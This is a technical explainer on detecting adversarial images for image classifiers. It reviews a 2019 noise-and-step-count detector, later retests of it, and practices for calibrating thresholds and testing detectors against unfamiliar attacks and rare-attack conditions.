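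| Test | PGD, small steps | PGD, medium | PGD, large | Carlini-Wagner, small steps | Carlini-Wagner, medium | Carlini-Wagner, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ alone | 58.5 | 13.2 | 6.6 | 68.2 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| K_t alone | 20.5 | 64.9 | 72.4 | 43.6 | 80.0 | 88.2 |
| K_u alone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 15.4 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Combined | 49.4 | 49.0 | 61.2 | 68.8 | 71.8 | 80.9 |

The first two rows show the trade-off. With small steps, the attacks failed the noise test more often than the K_t test. With larger steps, they nearly always passed the noise test but usually failed the K_t test. Neither test alone would have been safe, since the worst result was 6.6 per cent for the noise test (Δ) and 20.5 per cent for K_t.

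At a false positive rate of 20 per cent, the combined detector's lowest detection rate was 49.0 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for random flagging. At a false positive rate of 10 per cent, its lowest detection rate fell to 26.4 per cent.

For PGD with small steps, the combination caught 49.4 per cent of images, compared with 58.5 per cent for Δ alone. The combination divided the allowed false positives among the noise test, K_t and K_u, although K_u caught almost nothing.

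A detector's success against attackers who don't know about it can be a poor predictor of its success against those who do. In a separate baseline test at a false positive rate of 10 per cent, feature squeezing caught 73.7 per cent of uninformed attacks on ImageNet. It caught at most 0.2 per cent when the attacker knew about it.

The results varied with the network and the attack. On Inception-v3, another ImageNet network, the combined detector's worst result was 46.8 per cent at a 20 per cent false-positive rate and 19.9 per cent at a 10 per cent rate. On ResNet-101, reducing the attacker's limit to 0.03 raised the worst results at those rates to 57.1 and 41.8 per cent, because a smaller limit leaves the attacker less room to satisfy the tests.

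Another NeurIPS reviewer asked for a more exact version of the informed attack and a test with the Boundary Attack. The worst detection rate against the more exact version was 53.6 per cent at 20 per cent false positives, so it was not a stronger attack overall. As with the other attacks, the noise test alone was insufficient against the Boundary Attack, and adding the step counts made the detector much harder to evade.

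These worst cases cover only the attacks that Yu and colleagues tried. Their main table includes two attacks with three step sizes each, and a better attack could lower the detection rate further. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) independently re-evaluated thirteen published defences and defeated this detector.

### When the untargeted count matters

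K_u detected far fewer targeted attacks than random guessing would. A threshold that flagged the 20 per cent of genuine images with the highest K_u flagged at most 0.2 per cent of PGD images.

The running times of the tests suggest why. The K_u test took an average of 4.5 seconds on a genuine ImageNet photograph, 0.14 seconds on a targeted PGD image and 0.24 seconds on a targeted Carlini-Wagner image. Each step takes about the same time, so genuine photographs apparently needed about 20 to 30 times as many steps to lose their labels as the targeted adversarial images did. Zhao and colleagues flag such low counts. Yu and colleagues flagged only high values of K_u, but a lower limit might have caught many of these images.

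K_t showed the opposite pattern on ImageNet. Measuring it took 0.4 seconds for a genuine photograph, 1.1 seconds for a PGD image and 3.5 seconds for a Carlini-Wagner image. The same adversarial images could therefore be slow to reach a randomly chosen class and quick to leave their current one. One explanation is that a targeted attack places an image close to its original class but far from most others.

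The genuine photographs needed about eleven times as many steps for the untargeted attack (K_u) as for the targeted one (K_t). Distance alone can't explain this, because the nearest other class can't be farther away than a particular one. The difference is consistent with the tiny gradients on very confident predictions, so a threshold on high K_u may partly select for very low entropy.

Yu and colleagues nevertheless call K_u crucial against untargeted first attacks. An attacker who accepts any wrong class can simply push an image away from its original class, and the resulting image may be hard to move out of its new class in any direction. Against untargeted informed attacks on ImageNet, the full detector caught at least 99.4 per cent of PGD images and between 53.8 and 57.6 per cent of Carlini-Wagner images at a 20 per cent false positive rate. At a 10 per cent false positive rate, the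 lowest detection rate was 34.2 per cent.

Those figures are for all three tests together. They show that the detector performs better against untargeted PGD than against targeted PGD, but not how much of the improvement comes from K_u. To justify the extra computation for K_u, an engineer would need to know the detection rate without it, with the thresholds for Δ and K_t reset to give the same total false positive rate.

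### Why CIFAR-10 is a poor fit

On CIFAR-10, the informed attackers produced much more uneven results. With 20 per cent false positives, the percentages detected were:

| Test | PGD, small steps | PGD, medium | PGD, large | Carlini-Wagner, small steps | Carlini-Wagner, medium | Carlini-Wagner, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ alone | 100 | 99.1 | 79.2 | 42.2 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| K_t alone | 2.4 | 5.0 | 34.6 | 9.8 | 78.6 | 97.1 |
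| K_u alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined | 99.8 | 98.4 | 66.0 | 37.4 | 48.1 | 74.0 |

The combination's lowest detection rate was 37.4 per cent. At a stricter false positive rate of 10 per cent, the lowest was 18.7 per cent, less than twice what random flagging would achieve. That result was for PGD with large steps, where the combination had detected 66.0 per cent at the looser rate. Many of those images must have had readings between the two sets of thresholds.

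Yu and colleagues say that CIFAR-10 violates both of their assumptions, the first of which is that genuine images withstand noise. Their VGG-19 tolerated noise of only σ = 0.01, a tenth of what the ImageNet network could withstand. They blame a lack of data augmentation (training on altered copies of images) and a lack of variety in the training set. Noise at this level changes a pixel by about 2.5 on the 0–255 scale, while the attacker could change it by 25, so it's not surprising that the noise often failed to change the classification of a Carlini-Wagner image.

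The second assumption is that genuine images lie close to other classes. Genuine CIFAR-10 images tend to be farther from the boundary than ImageNet photographs, because they have about a fiftieth as many values and so give an attacker fewer small changes to add up. An adversarial image therefore has to be very deep in the wrong class before its step count stands out.

These two explanations are hard to reconcile. If the boundary were flat, weak noise could push an image across it only if the image were already close. The network may instead misclassify noisy images because they look unlike its training images, in which case low tolerance for noise would be a poor guide to the distance to the boundary in the gradient direction.

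K_u detected no adversarial images on CIFAR-10, where overconfident predictions made the untargeted step count useless. The test still used part of the allowance for false positives and most of the running time, so the detector would probably be better without it on this network.

Yu and colleagues compared their detector with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using a reduced perturbation limit of 0.03. Under their strongest PGD attack, the detector caught 84.0 per cent of images, while the adversarially trained network classified 45.8 per cent of attacked images correctly. The two defences had similar drawbacks on genuine images. Adversarial training reduced accuracy from 95.3 to 87.3 per cent, and the detector rejected about 10 per cent of genuine images.

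The comparison favours the detector in two ways. An adversarially trained network that classifies an adversarial image correctly gives the user the right label, which a detector that only flags the image does not. Yu and colleagues also compared the defences only on PGD, although the detector's lowest CIFAR-10 detection rate at a 20 per cent false positive rate was on Carlini-Wagner images.

### The running time

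The step counts make the detector slow. The average times in seconds per image were:

| Images | Δ | K_t | K_u | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, genuine | 0.07 | 0.40 | 4.51 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet, PGD | 0.09 | 1.06 | 0.14 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 0.11 | 3.46 | 0.24 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10, genuine | 0.01 | 0.38 | 5.23 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.01 | 0.27 | 9.63 | 9.9 |

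Checking a genuine photograph takes about 5 seconds on either dataset, and computing K_u takes up at least 90 per cent of that time. Yu and colleagues explain that the cap on steps has to be high to avoid flagging too many genuine images. They acknowledge that the method could be too slow for practical use.

Since one high reading is enough to flag an image, the detector can run the noise test first, then K_t, and skip K_u if either gives a high reading. This saves time on many adversarial images, but not on genuine images that pass, because the detector has to complete all three tests before accepting an image. In most applications, those genuine images make up nearly all the traffic.

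Dropping K_u would save much more time, reducing the time for a genuine ImageNet photograph to about half a second. According to the table of informed attacks, this would hardly affect the detection of targeted PGD, and it would let the other two tests use K_u's share of the false positives. It would also weaken protection against untargeted attacks, though nobody appears to have published by how much.

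### Retests on other networks

Abusnaina (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph*, tested the detector as a baseline for a new method. The networks were a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10, a DenseNet-121 for ImageNet and a ResNet-20 for STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. All the attacks were untargeted, and the attackers did not know about the detector. Its AUROCs were:

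| First attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.844 | 0.726 | 0.579 |
| PGD | 0.586 | 0.860 | 0.865 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.910 | 0.808 | 0.811 |
| AutoAttack | 0.535 | not tested | 0.640 |
| Square Attack | 0.958 | not tested | 0.806 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.907 | 0.632 | 0.597 |

On CIFAR-10, the detector did well against the Square Attack but was little better than chance against PGD and AutoAttack, a standard sequence of strong attacks that includes two versions of PGD. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' warning about the dataset.

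The ImageNet result for PGD is harder to reconcile with the original study. A detector that catches 97.6 per cent of attacks while flagging 5 per cent of genuine images must have an AUROC of at least 0.927, because its detection rate can only rise as the threshold becomes less strict. The retest gave 0.860. It used a different network and a perturbation limit of 0.02 instead of 0.03, and the original study concentrated on targeted attacks. AUROC also requires a single suspicion score, but the detector has three separate thresholds, so how the retest merged the readings could have affected the result.

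The low scores against the Boundary Attack on ImageNet and STL-10 are also surprising, because this attack leaves images near the decision boundary, where the noise test should detect them. Abusnaina reports only the combined score, so it is unclear whether the noise test failed or the step counts obscured its signal.

The AUROCs are probably somewhat too high, because Abusnaina discarded every image that the network misclassified before an attack. The retest also confirmed that the method is slow. It took an average of 14.05 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 5.66 seconds on ImageNet, compared with about 1.5 seconds for the new method.

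Two later papers list results for the detector, but they add little independent evidence. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the same CIFAR-10 figures as Abusnaina. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) reports averages over five runs on the same two networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and none differs from the 2021 figure by more than 0.001.

No one seems to have published a retest of the 2019 detector on a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, or on any other recent architecture. Yun and colleagues tested their own detector on a transformer, but their main comparison with the 2019 detector uses only the ResNet and the DenseNet, both designs about a decade old. The 2019 detector's noise level, step sizes and thresholds all depend on the classifier, so the older results are a weak guide to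 how well it would work on a transformer.

One part of Yun and colleagues' detector uses similar measurements without a second attack. It disturbs the image with up to six transformations learned from genuine images and measures how far each new output is from complete certainty in the original label. It multiplies this distance by the prediction entropy and divides the product by the change in the network's internal values. A high result means the prediction was uncertain and changed a lot while the internal values changed little.

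This score had a higher AUROC than the 2019 detector in all eight tests with uninformed attackers, five on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.941 to 0.996, while the 2019 detector's ranged from 0.536 to 0.958. However, this score requires the engineer to fit the transformations to each classifier, which the noise test and step counts do not.

Attackers who know about the detector are a serious problem for the newer method too. Yun and colleagues combined the score with a second score based on inconsistencies between the network's layers, and tested the result on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, these attackers fooled both the detector and the classifier on 77 to 79 per cent of the images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly.

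## Setting thresholds and testing the detector against unfamiliar attacks

An engineer who tunes a detector on the same attacks that later test it learns little about how it will handle others. The safest course is to set the thresholds on genuine images before running any test. The work has four steps:

1. Divide a large collection of genuine images into three sets. The images should resemble those the classifier will receive in use, and should include some that it mislabels.
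2. Use the first set to choose the settings of each measurement, such as the noise level and the second attack's step size and cap.
3. Measure every image in the second set, and place the thresholds so that the detector flags an agreed share of them, such as 5 per cent.
4. Attack the images in the third set, and run the finished detector on both the genuine and the attacked versions.

An engineer who adjusts a threshold after step 4 needs new images and new attacks for the next test, because the old ones have influenced the threshold.

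### Fixing the false positive rate

If high readings are suspicious and the target false positive rate is α, the threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of the readings in the second set. With 1,000 genuine images and a target of 5 per cent, the threshold lies between the 50th and 51st highest readings.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) applies this rule to vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The detector uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal values as a long list of features, most of them zero. It counts how many of 256 features associated with a known attack are active. The threshold was set on 100 genuine images, with a target of 2 per cent.

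With only 100 calibration images, the threshold depends on the two or three highest readings, and the true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.6 to 7 per cent. The published precision and detection rates imply false positive rates of 0 to 5 per cent for the best version of the detector, even on familiar kinds of image. Some of that spread arises because the test sets also had only 100 genuine images each. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 5 per cent, the likely range would be about 3.8 to 6.5 per cent, and with 10,000, about 4.6 to 5.4 per cent.

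Step counts are whole numbers, which limits the false positive rates a threshold can produce. Suppose 3 per cent of genuine images flip at the first step and another 6 per cent at the second. A detector that flags low counts can then have a false positive rate of 3 per cent or 9 per cent, but not 5 per cent. Smaller attack steps reduce this problem.

A threshold also stops working when the genuine images change. Researchers calibrated a version of the sparse-autoencoder detector on everyday photographs and ran it on medical images. The target was still to flag 2 per cent of genuine images, but the results imply that the detector flagged about 41 per cent of the genuine medical images. When they used a different attack to choose the 256 features, the readings shifted the other way, and the detector flagged only about 1 per cent of genuine medical images but caught only 66 per cent of the adversarial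 ones. An operator can watch for such shifts by tracking the share of images flagged each day, since a sudden rise may mean that the camera or the subject matter has changed.

### Two limits and several tests

Entropy needs a lower and an upper limit, and the step count may also need both if genuine images take many steps to flip. The noise score usually needs only an upper limit.

Each extra limit adds false alarms. If three independent tests each flag 5 per cent of genuine images, 0.95³, or 85.7 per cent, pass all three, and the detector flags the other 14.3 per cent. With two limits on entropy, two on the step count and one on the noise score, each set at 5 per cent, the detector flags 23 per cent of genuine images.

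If three independent tests are to flag 5 per cent of genuine images in total, each may flag only 1 − 0.95^(1/3), or 1.7 per cent. In practice the tests tend to flag some of the same ambiguous images, so this correction is stricter than necessary. The engineer can instead turn each reading into a rank, the share of genuine images with a reading at least as suspicious. An image might rank at 3 per cent for entropy, 20 per cent for noise and 0.8 per cent for step count, and its combined score is the smallest of these, 0.8 per cent. The engineer then computes this score for a separate set of genuine images and sets one threshold that flags 5 per cent of them. This accounts for the overlap between tests without the engineer having to estimate it.

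### Learning from known attacks

Instead of setting thresholds by hand, an engineer can train a detector on examples of known attacks. The detector can learn which combinations of entropy and step count are suspicious, but it may also learn patterns specific to those attacks.

Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, illustrated this with points in a plane. They trained a classifier on two overlapping clouds of points and attacked it with PGD in two ways. One version raised the usual cross-entropy loss, which pushed points across the boundary into the wrong class. The other raised the Gini impurity,

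1 − √(p₁² + … + pₘ²)

which is highest when all classes are equally likely, so it moved points to where the classifier was least certain. They then trained a simple detector on each kind of point. The one trained on cross-entropy points was 71 per cent accurate on that attack and 62 per cent on the other. The one trained on Gini points fell from 87 to 63 per cent. Training on both gave 66.3 per cent on cross-entropy points and 79.8 per cent on Gini points, so the broader detector was somewhat worse on each attack than the specialist.

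*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) reports a similar drop for a detector tested on photographs. The detector makes ten altered copies of each image by flipping, blurring, covering or compressing it. It then measures how often the label changes, how much the network's internal values vary, and the average prediction entropy. Another part of the system learns to recognise five types of attack: FGSM, PGD, adversarial patches, changes of texture or context, and geometric distortions.

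On small ImageNet photographs, the average AUROC for these five attack types was 0.918, with 0.961 for FGSM and 0.942 for PGD. AUROC fell to 0.865 when Boughdiri and colleagues combined PGD with rotation and scaling, a mixture missing from the training data. They report values of about 0.84 to 0.86 for AutoAttack, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which were also unfamiliar. They say that the final stage learned from genuine images only, but this is hard to reconcile with its six output categories, five of which are attacks.

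Calibrating the threshold on genuine images keeps the false positive rate independent of any attack, but it does not guarantee good detection. The designer must still decide what to measure and whether high or low values are suspicious, usually based on experience with known attacks. The sparse-autoencoder detector, for example, takes its threshold from genuine images but its 256 features from a known attack.

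### What the test set should contain

A test set should contain images that fail in different ways. For a detector based on entropy, noise and step counts, a reasonable minimum is:

| First attack | Settings to vary | Weakness it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Limits from 2 to 16 on the 0–255 scale | Images with ordinary readings on every test |
| PGD, fixed number of steps | Limits from 1 to 16, and 10 to 200 steps | No lower limit on entropy |
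| BIM, stopping when the label changes | Step size | No lower limit on step count |
| Carlini-Wagner | κ from 0 to 20 | A gap between the lower and upper limits |
| JSMA | Size of each pixel change | Reliance on changes spread over the whole image |
| Square Attack and HopSkipJump | Number of queries | Reliance on traces that gradient-based attacks leave |

The engineer should include targeted and untargeted versions of the attacks where both exist. At least some of the attacks used to make the adversarial images should also work differently from the attack used to count the steps. If BIM is used for both, it follows the same classifier's gradients each time, and the count may be lower than it would be for an image from a query-based attack.

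Some attacks fail, leaving an altered image that the classifier still labels correctly. If these images count as adversarial, the detection rate depends partly on harmless cases. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, therefore report the share of all attempts that fool both the classifier and the detector:

success under detection = attack success rate × share of successful attacks missed

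Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images, 600 of them fool the classifier, and the detector flags 480 of those. The detection rate is 80 per cent, and 12 per cent of the attempts get through. If a weaker attack fools the classifier on only 100 of 1,000 images and the detector misses half of them, the detection rate falls to 50 per cent, but only 5 per cent of the attempts get through. The engineer should publish both figures, because the danger to the whole system depends on how often an attack fools the classifier as well as on the detection rate.

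Averages can hide a serious weakness. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, Yu and colleagues' ImageNet results for uninformed attackers average 85.6 per cent over two attacks at two limits, but the lowest of the four is 57.0 per cent. The worst result should be reported beside the average, because an attacker can use the attack that produced it every time.

### Scoring several attacks on the same image

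MEAD sets a stricter standard than a detector's worst result against any single attack. Granese and colleagues attack each image in many ways, discard the attempts that fail to fool the classifier, and count the image as detected only if the detector flags all the rest. If a detector catches 90 of 100 images under each of two attacks but misses a different ten each time, its worst result for a single attack is 90 per cent, while its MEAD score is 80 per cent.

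Granese and colleagues ran most of their gradient-based attacks with four objectives: cross-entropy, Gini impurity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Fisher-Rao distance. The last two measure how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the original image. They tested five detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and trained three of them on PGD images with a single perturbation limit of about 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

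The table below covers PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 that limit the L1 norm, the sum of all the pixel changes. It gives the percentage of genuine images that each detector must flag in order to catch 95 per cent of the adversarial ones, averaged over seven limits:

| Detector | Trained on attacks? | Cross-entropy only | Gini only | All four objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scene statistics | Yes | 75.7 | 78.2 | 81.6 |
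| Kernel density and uncertainty | Yes | 88.6 | 92.3 | 95.7 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Yes | 82.1 | 49.9 | 95.4 |
| Feature squeezing | No | 25.1 | 67.6 | 64.8 |
| MagNet (autoencoder) | No | 93.5 | 93.2 | 93.7 |

Feature squeezing looks by far the best in the cross-entropy column, but its false positive rate rises from 25.1 to 67.6 per cent when the attacker maximises Gini impurity. Granese and colleagues suggest that detectors trained only on genuine images mistake points near the boundary for genuine ones. This explanation seems at odds with feature squeezing's success on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images, which also lie near the boundary.

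Another possible reason is that the Gini attack flattens the whole output. If squeezing changes the probabilities from (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) to (0.33, 0.35, 0.32), the label changes, but the L1 distance is only 0.04. The entropy before squeezing is 1.098, almost the maximum for three classes. An upper limit on entropy would therefore catch an image that the disturbance test misses, which is a good reason to use both.

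On CIFAR-10, the detector with the best AUROC under MEAD was natural scene statistics, which looks for unusual patterns in pixel values. It averaged 0.718 over all the groups of attacks, but had to flag 66.1 per cent of genuine images to catch 95 per cent of adversarial ones. Detection was easier on MNIST, where MagNet reached an AUROC of 0.934. Detectors trained on attacks were not clearly better than the others on either dataset.

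MEAD scores are hard to compare, partly because they tend to fall as researchers add attacks, each of which is another chance for the detector to fail. Granese and colleagues say this is why L-infinity attacks seemed harder to detect, since that group combined several kinds of attack at the same limit. But a MEAD score can also be slightly better than the score for a single objective, as it is for feature squeezing in the table. If the cross-entropy attack fails on an image but the other three succeed and the detector flags all three, the image counts as a success under MEAD and is left out of the cross-entropy result.

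The averages also include very large perturbations, with L-infinity limits as high as 0.5, which lets the attacker change every pixel by up to half its range. Although MEAD assumes that attackers do not know about the detector, they would need some feedback from it to pick the version of each image that gets through. The score understates how well the detector would do against an attacker with a single attempt and no feedback. An attacker who knows about the detector could do more damage than the score indicates.

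### Choosing features with one attack and testing on another

In *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*, the researchers chose the 256 features with SSA-CWA, an attack from 2023, and tested the detector on two stronger, unfamiliar attacks from 2025, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. All three attacks make an image that fools other models and may also fool the target.

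They used competition photographs (NIPS17), everyday photographs (LLaVA) and medical images. One version of the detector read a single layer near the point where visual information enters the language model. Another averaged the counts from three layers, including the first block of the vision network. The percentages of M-Attack images detected were:

| Images | One layer, features from M-Attack | One layer, features from SSA-CWA | Three layers, features from M-Attack | Three layers, features from SSA-CWA |
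|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 | 95 | 35 | 100 | 99 |
| LLaVA | 86 | 58 | 99 | 99 |
| Medical | 79 | 30 | 91 | 90 |

The results for FOA-Attack were similar. Averaged over both attacks, switching to unfamiliar features reduced the detection rate by 46.6 percentage points with one layer and 1.0 point with three. With one layer, the detection rate of a simpler detector that compared internal values directly fell from 87 to 4 per cent on NIPS17, but with three layers it also caught all the images. Combining layers therefore contributed at least as much to the improvement as the sparse autoencoder did.

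The single-layer failure would not have been apparent from precision alone. On NIPS17, the detector missed 65 of the 100 attacks, yet 92.1 per cent of the images it flagged were adversarial because it flagged only about 3 genuine images. A detector can miss most attacks of one kind and still have a low false positive rate, and nothing in its daily output would reveal the problem.

The three-layer results are encouraging, but the test was less strict than it looks. M-Attack and FOA-Attack activated almost the same features, so testing on both was little more than testing on one unfamiliar attack. The researchers had also used FOA-Attack to identify the three best layers in preliminary experiments. In a stricter test, they would choose the layers, features and threshold without using either attack, then test the detector on attacks that work in several different ways.

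The same procedure works for entropy, noise and step counts. The engineer chooses the settings using one attack family, tests the detector on all the others, and repeats this for each family. A result that holds only when the tuning and test attacks match is a poor predictor of performance in use.

### Why AutoAttack's default images are a narrow test

AutoAttack should not be the whole test set, although researchers often test defences with it. It is usually limited to changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of classifiers that resist attack, uses AutoAttack to compare them on equal terms. The project also invites tests with attacks tailored to each defence, to prevent engineers from fitting their defences to AutoAttack.

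The choice of attack matters a great deal when testing detectors, though it may matter little when comparing classifiers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025) measured the robustness of 326 ImageNet models with FGSM and PGD, and a comparison with AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions.

Lorenz and colleagues used a detector that looks for unusual frequencies, meaning how rapidly values change across an image or across the network's internal maps. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) had found that AutoAttack leaves systematic traces there, although the pixels themselves give no obvious clue. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the percentages were:

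| First attack | Attack succeeded | Successful attacks missed | Genuine images flagged | Attempts that got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, limit 8 | 100 | 0.3 | 6 | 0.3 |
| AutoAttack, limit 4 | 100 | 2.7 | 22 | 2.7 |
| AutoAttack, limit 2 | 94.4 | 16.0 | 29 | 15.1 |
| AutoAttack, limit 1 | 56.4 | 33.3 | 46 | 18.8 |
| AutoAttack, limit 0.5 | 23.1 | 51.0 | 47 | 11.8 |
| DeepFool | 100 | 47.0 | 50 | 47.0 |
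| Carlini-Wagner | 100 | 40.7 | 58 | 40.7 |

The false positive rates can be derived from the published scores, assuming the genuine and adversarial groups were the same size. The detector is nearly perfect against AutoAttack at a limit of 8, but does little better than chance at 0.5 or against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. AutoAttack is most dangerous to this system at a limit of 1. It fools the classifier less often than at 8, but the detector misses so many more of the successful images that about 60 times as many attempts get through.

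With larger images, the detector's miss rate varied more from one attack to another. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, it missed 0.3 per cent of AutoAttack images when the limit was 8, and 14 per cent when the limit was 0.5. It missed about half of the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images.

AutoAttack also provides less variety than one would expect from its four attacks. It runs two versions of PGD, a minimum-distortion attack called FAB, and the Square Attack in turn, passing on only the images that the network still classifies correctly. Ordinary PGD alone fooled this CIFAR-10 network on 99.3 per cent of images, so on an undefended classifier, nearly all of AutoAttack's images in the test set probably come from its first attack and hardly any from FAB or Square.

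An attack that is hard for one detector to catch can be easy for another. DeepFool and ordinary Carlini-Wagner images evade the frequency detector because the changes are so small, but those images lie close to the decision boundary, where noise and low step counts should reveal them. In Abusnaina's retest of the combined noise and step-count detector on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack was the hardest attack to detect and Carlini-Wagner one of the easiest, so success on one kind of image is weak evidence of success on the other.

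### When attacks are rare

Most test sets contain about as many adversarial images as genuine ones, but attacks may be very rare in ordinary use. Yu and colleagues' best-known result is a detection rate of 97.6 per cent for PGD at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. If an operator received 10,000 images, 10 of them adversarial, the detector would catch about 10 adversarial images (0.976 × 10) but also flag about 500 genuine ones (0.05 × 9,990), so only about 2 per cent of its flags would be correct.

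The result depends mainly on how common attacks are:

| Adversarial images in 10,000 | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 98 | 495 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 976 | 450 | 68% |

The same calculation applies to precision figures from balanced test sets. In the three-layer test on medical images, the sparse-autoencoder detector caught 90 per cent of M-Attack images with a precision of 97.8 per cent and flagged about 2 per cent of genuine images. If only 10 in 10,000 images were adversarial, it would catch 9 and raise about 200 false alarms, so its precision would fall to about 4 per cent.

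If one image in a thousand is adversarial, the false positive rate has to fall to about 0.1 per cent for half the flags to be correct. The engineer would need at least 10,000 genuine images to set a threshold this strict, because even then only 10 would fall above it. The detection rate would also fall, perhaps by a lot. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their false positive rate remains relatively high, because all three readings vary widely from image to image and no threshold completely separates genuine images from adversarial ones.

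A second test can help if the operator treats a flag as a reason to check the image again. If two independent tests each flag 5 per cent of genuine images and 97.6 per cent of adversarial ones, only 0.25 per cent of genuine images will trigger both. In the example, that leaves about 25 false alarms and 9.5 correct flags, so 28 per cent of the flags are correct. Real tests share some errors, so the actual gain will be smaller.

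### Running the cheap tests first

It makes sense to measure entropy first and count steps last. Entropy needs no extra passes through the classifier, a noise test with ten draws needs ten, and a BIM step count that stops after 35 steps needs up to 70, counting forward and backward passes.

This order alone saves little computation on genuine images, which still go through every test. The operator can save more by using the early tests as screens and passing on only images with unusual readings. Suppose 30 per cent of 10,000 images are passed on after the entropy test, and half of those after the noise test. The noise tests then take 30,000 passes and the step counts at most 105,000. Running both tests on every image would take up to 800,000 passes.

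The screens can be loose because they do not reject any images, and a false alarm at this stage only adds computing time. If 15 per cent of genuine images reach the step-count test and the overall target for false alarms is 5 per cent, that test can flag a third of them. The engineer should set its threshold on the genuine images that reach it, because these are more ambiguous and will probably flip in fewer steps than average.

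If a stage rejects images outright, later tests cannot correct its mistakes. The first stage of the detector by Boughdiri and colleagues wrongly rejects 3.8 per cent of genuine images. They describe this stage as an early filter, but their published algorithm runs every stage on every image, so as written the filter saves no time.

Screening lowers the detection rate because an adversarial image has to look unusual at every stage to be caught. If half of the FGSM images have unusual entropy, 70 per cent of those react strongly to noise, and the step count catches 90 per cent of those that do, the detector catches 31.5 per cent overall. The entropy check immediately rules out any image with ordinary entropy, including many FGSM images and Carlini-Wagner images with a well-chosen κ.

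A strict sequence would also miss many of the most confident adversarial images. Their very low entropy makes them suspicious, but noise hardly affects them, so the noise test would accept them before the step count could show how deep in the wrong class they are. A better design sends images with very low entropy straight to the step count, sets an upper limit on that count, and uses the noise test only for images with high entropy.

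Images with ordinary entropy would still get no further check. The operator could catch those close to the boundary by running the noise test on every image, which would take 100,000 passes in this example. Spot checks are a poor substitute because, if ten adversarial images pass the screens, a full check of a random 1 per cent of the accepted images has only about a 10 per cent chance of including any of them. To measure these losses before the detector goes into use, the engineer should run every test on every image in the attacked test set and count how many the screens would have let through.
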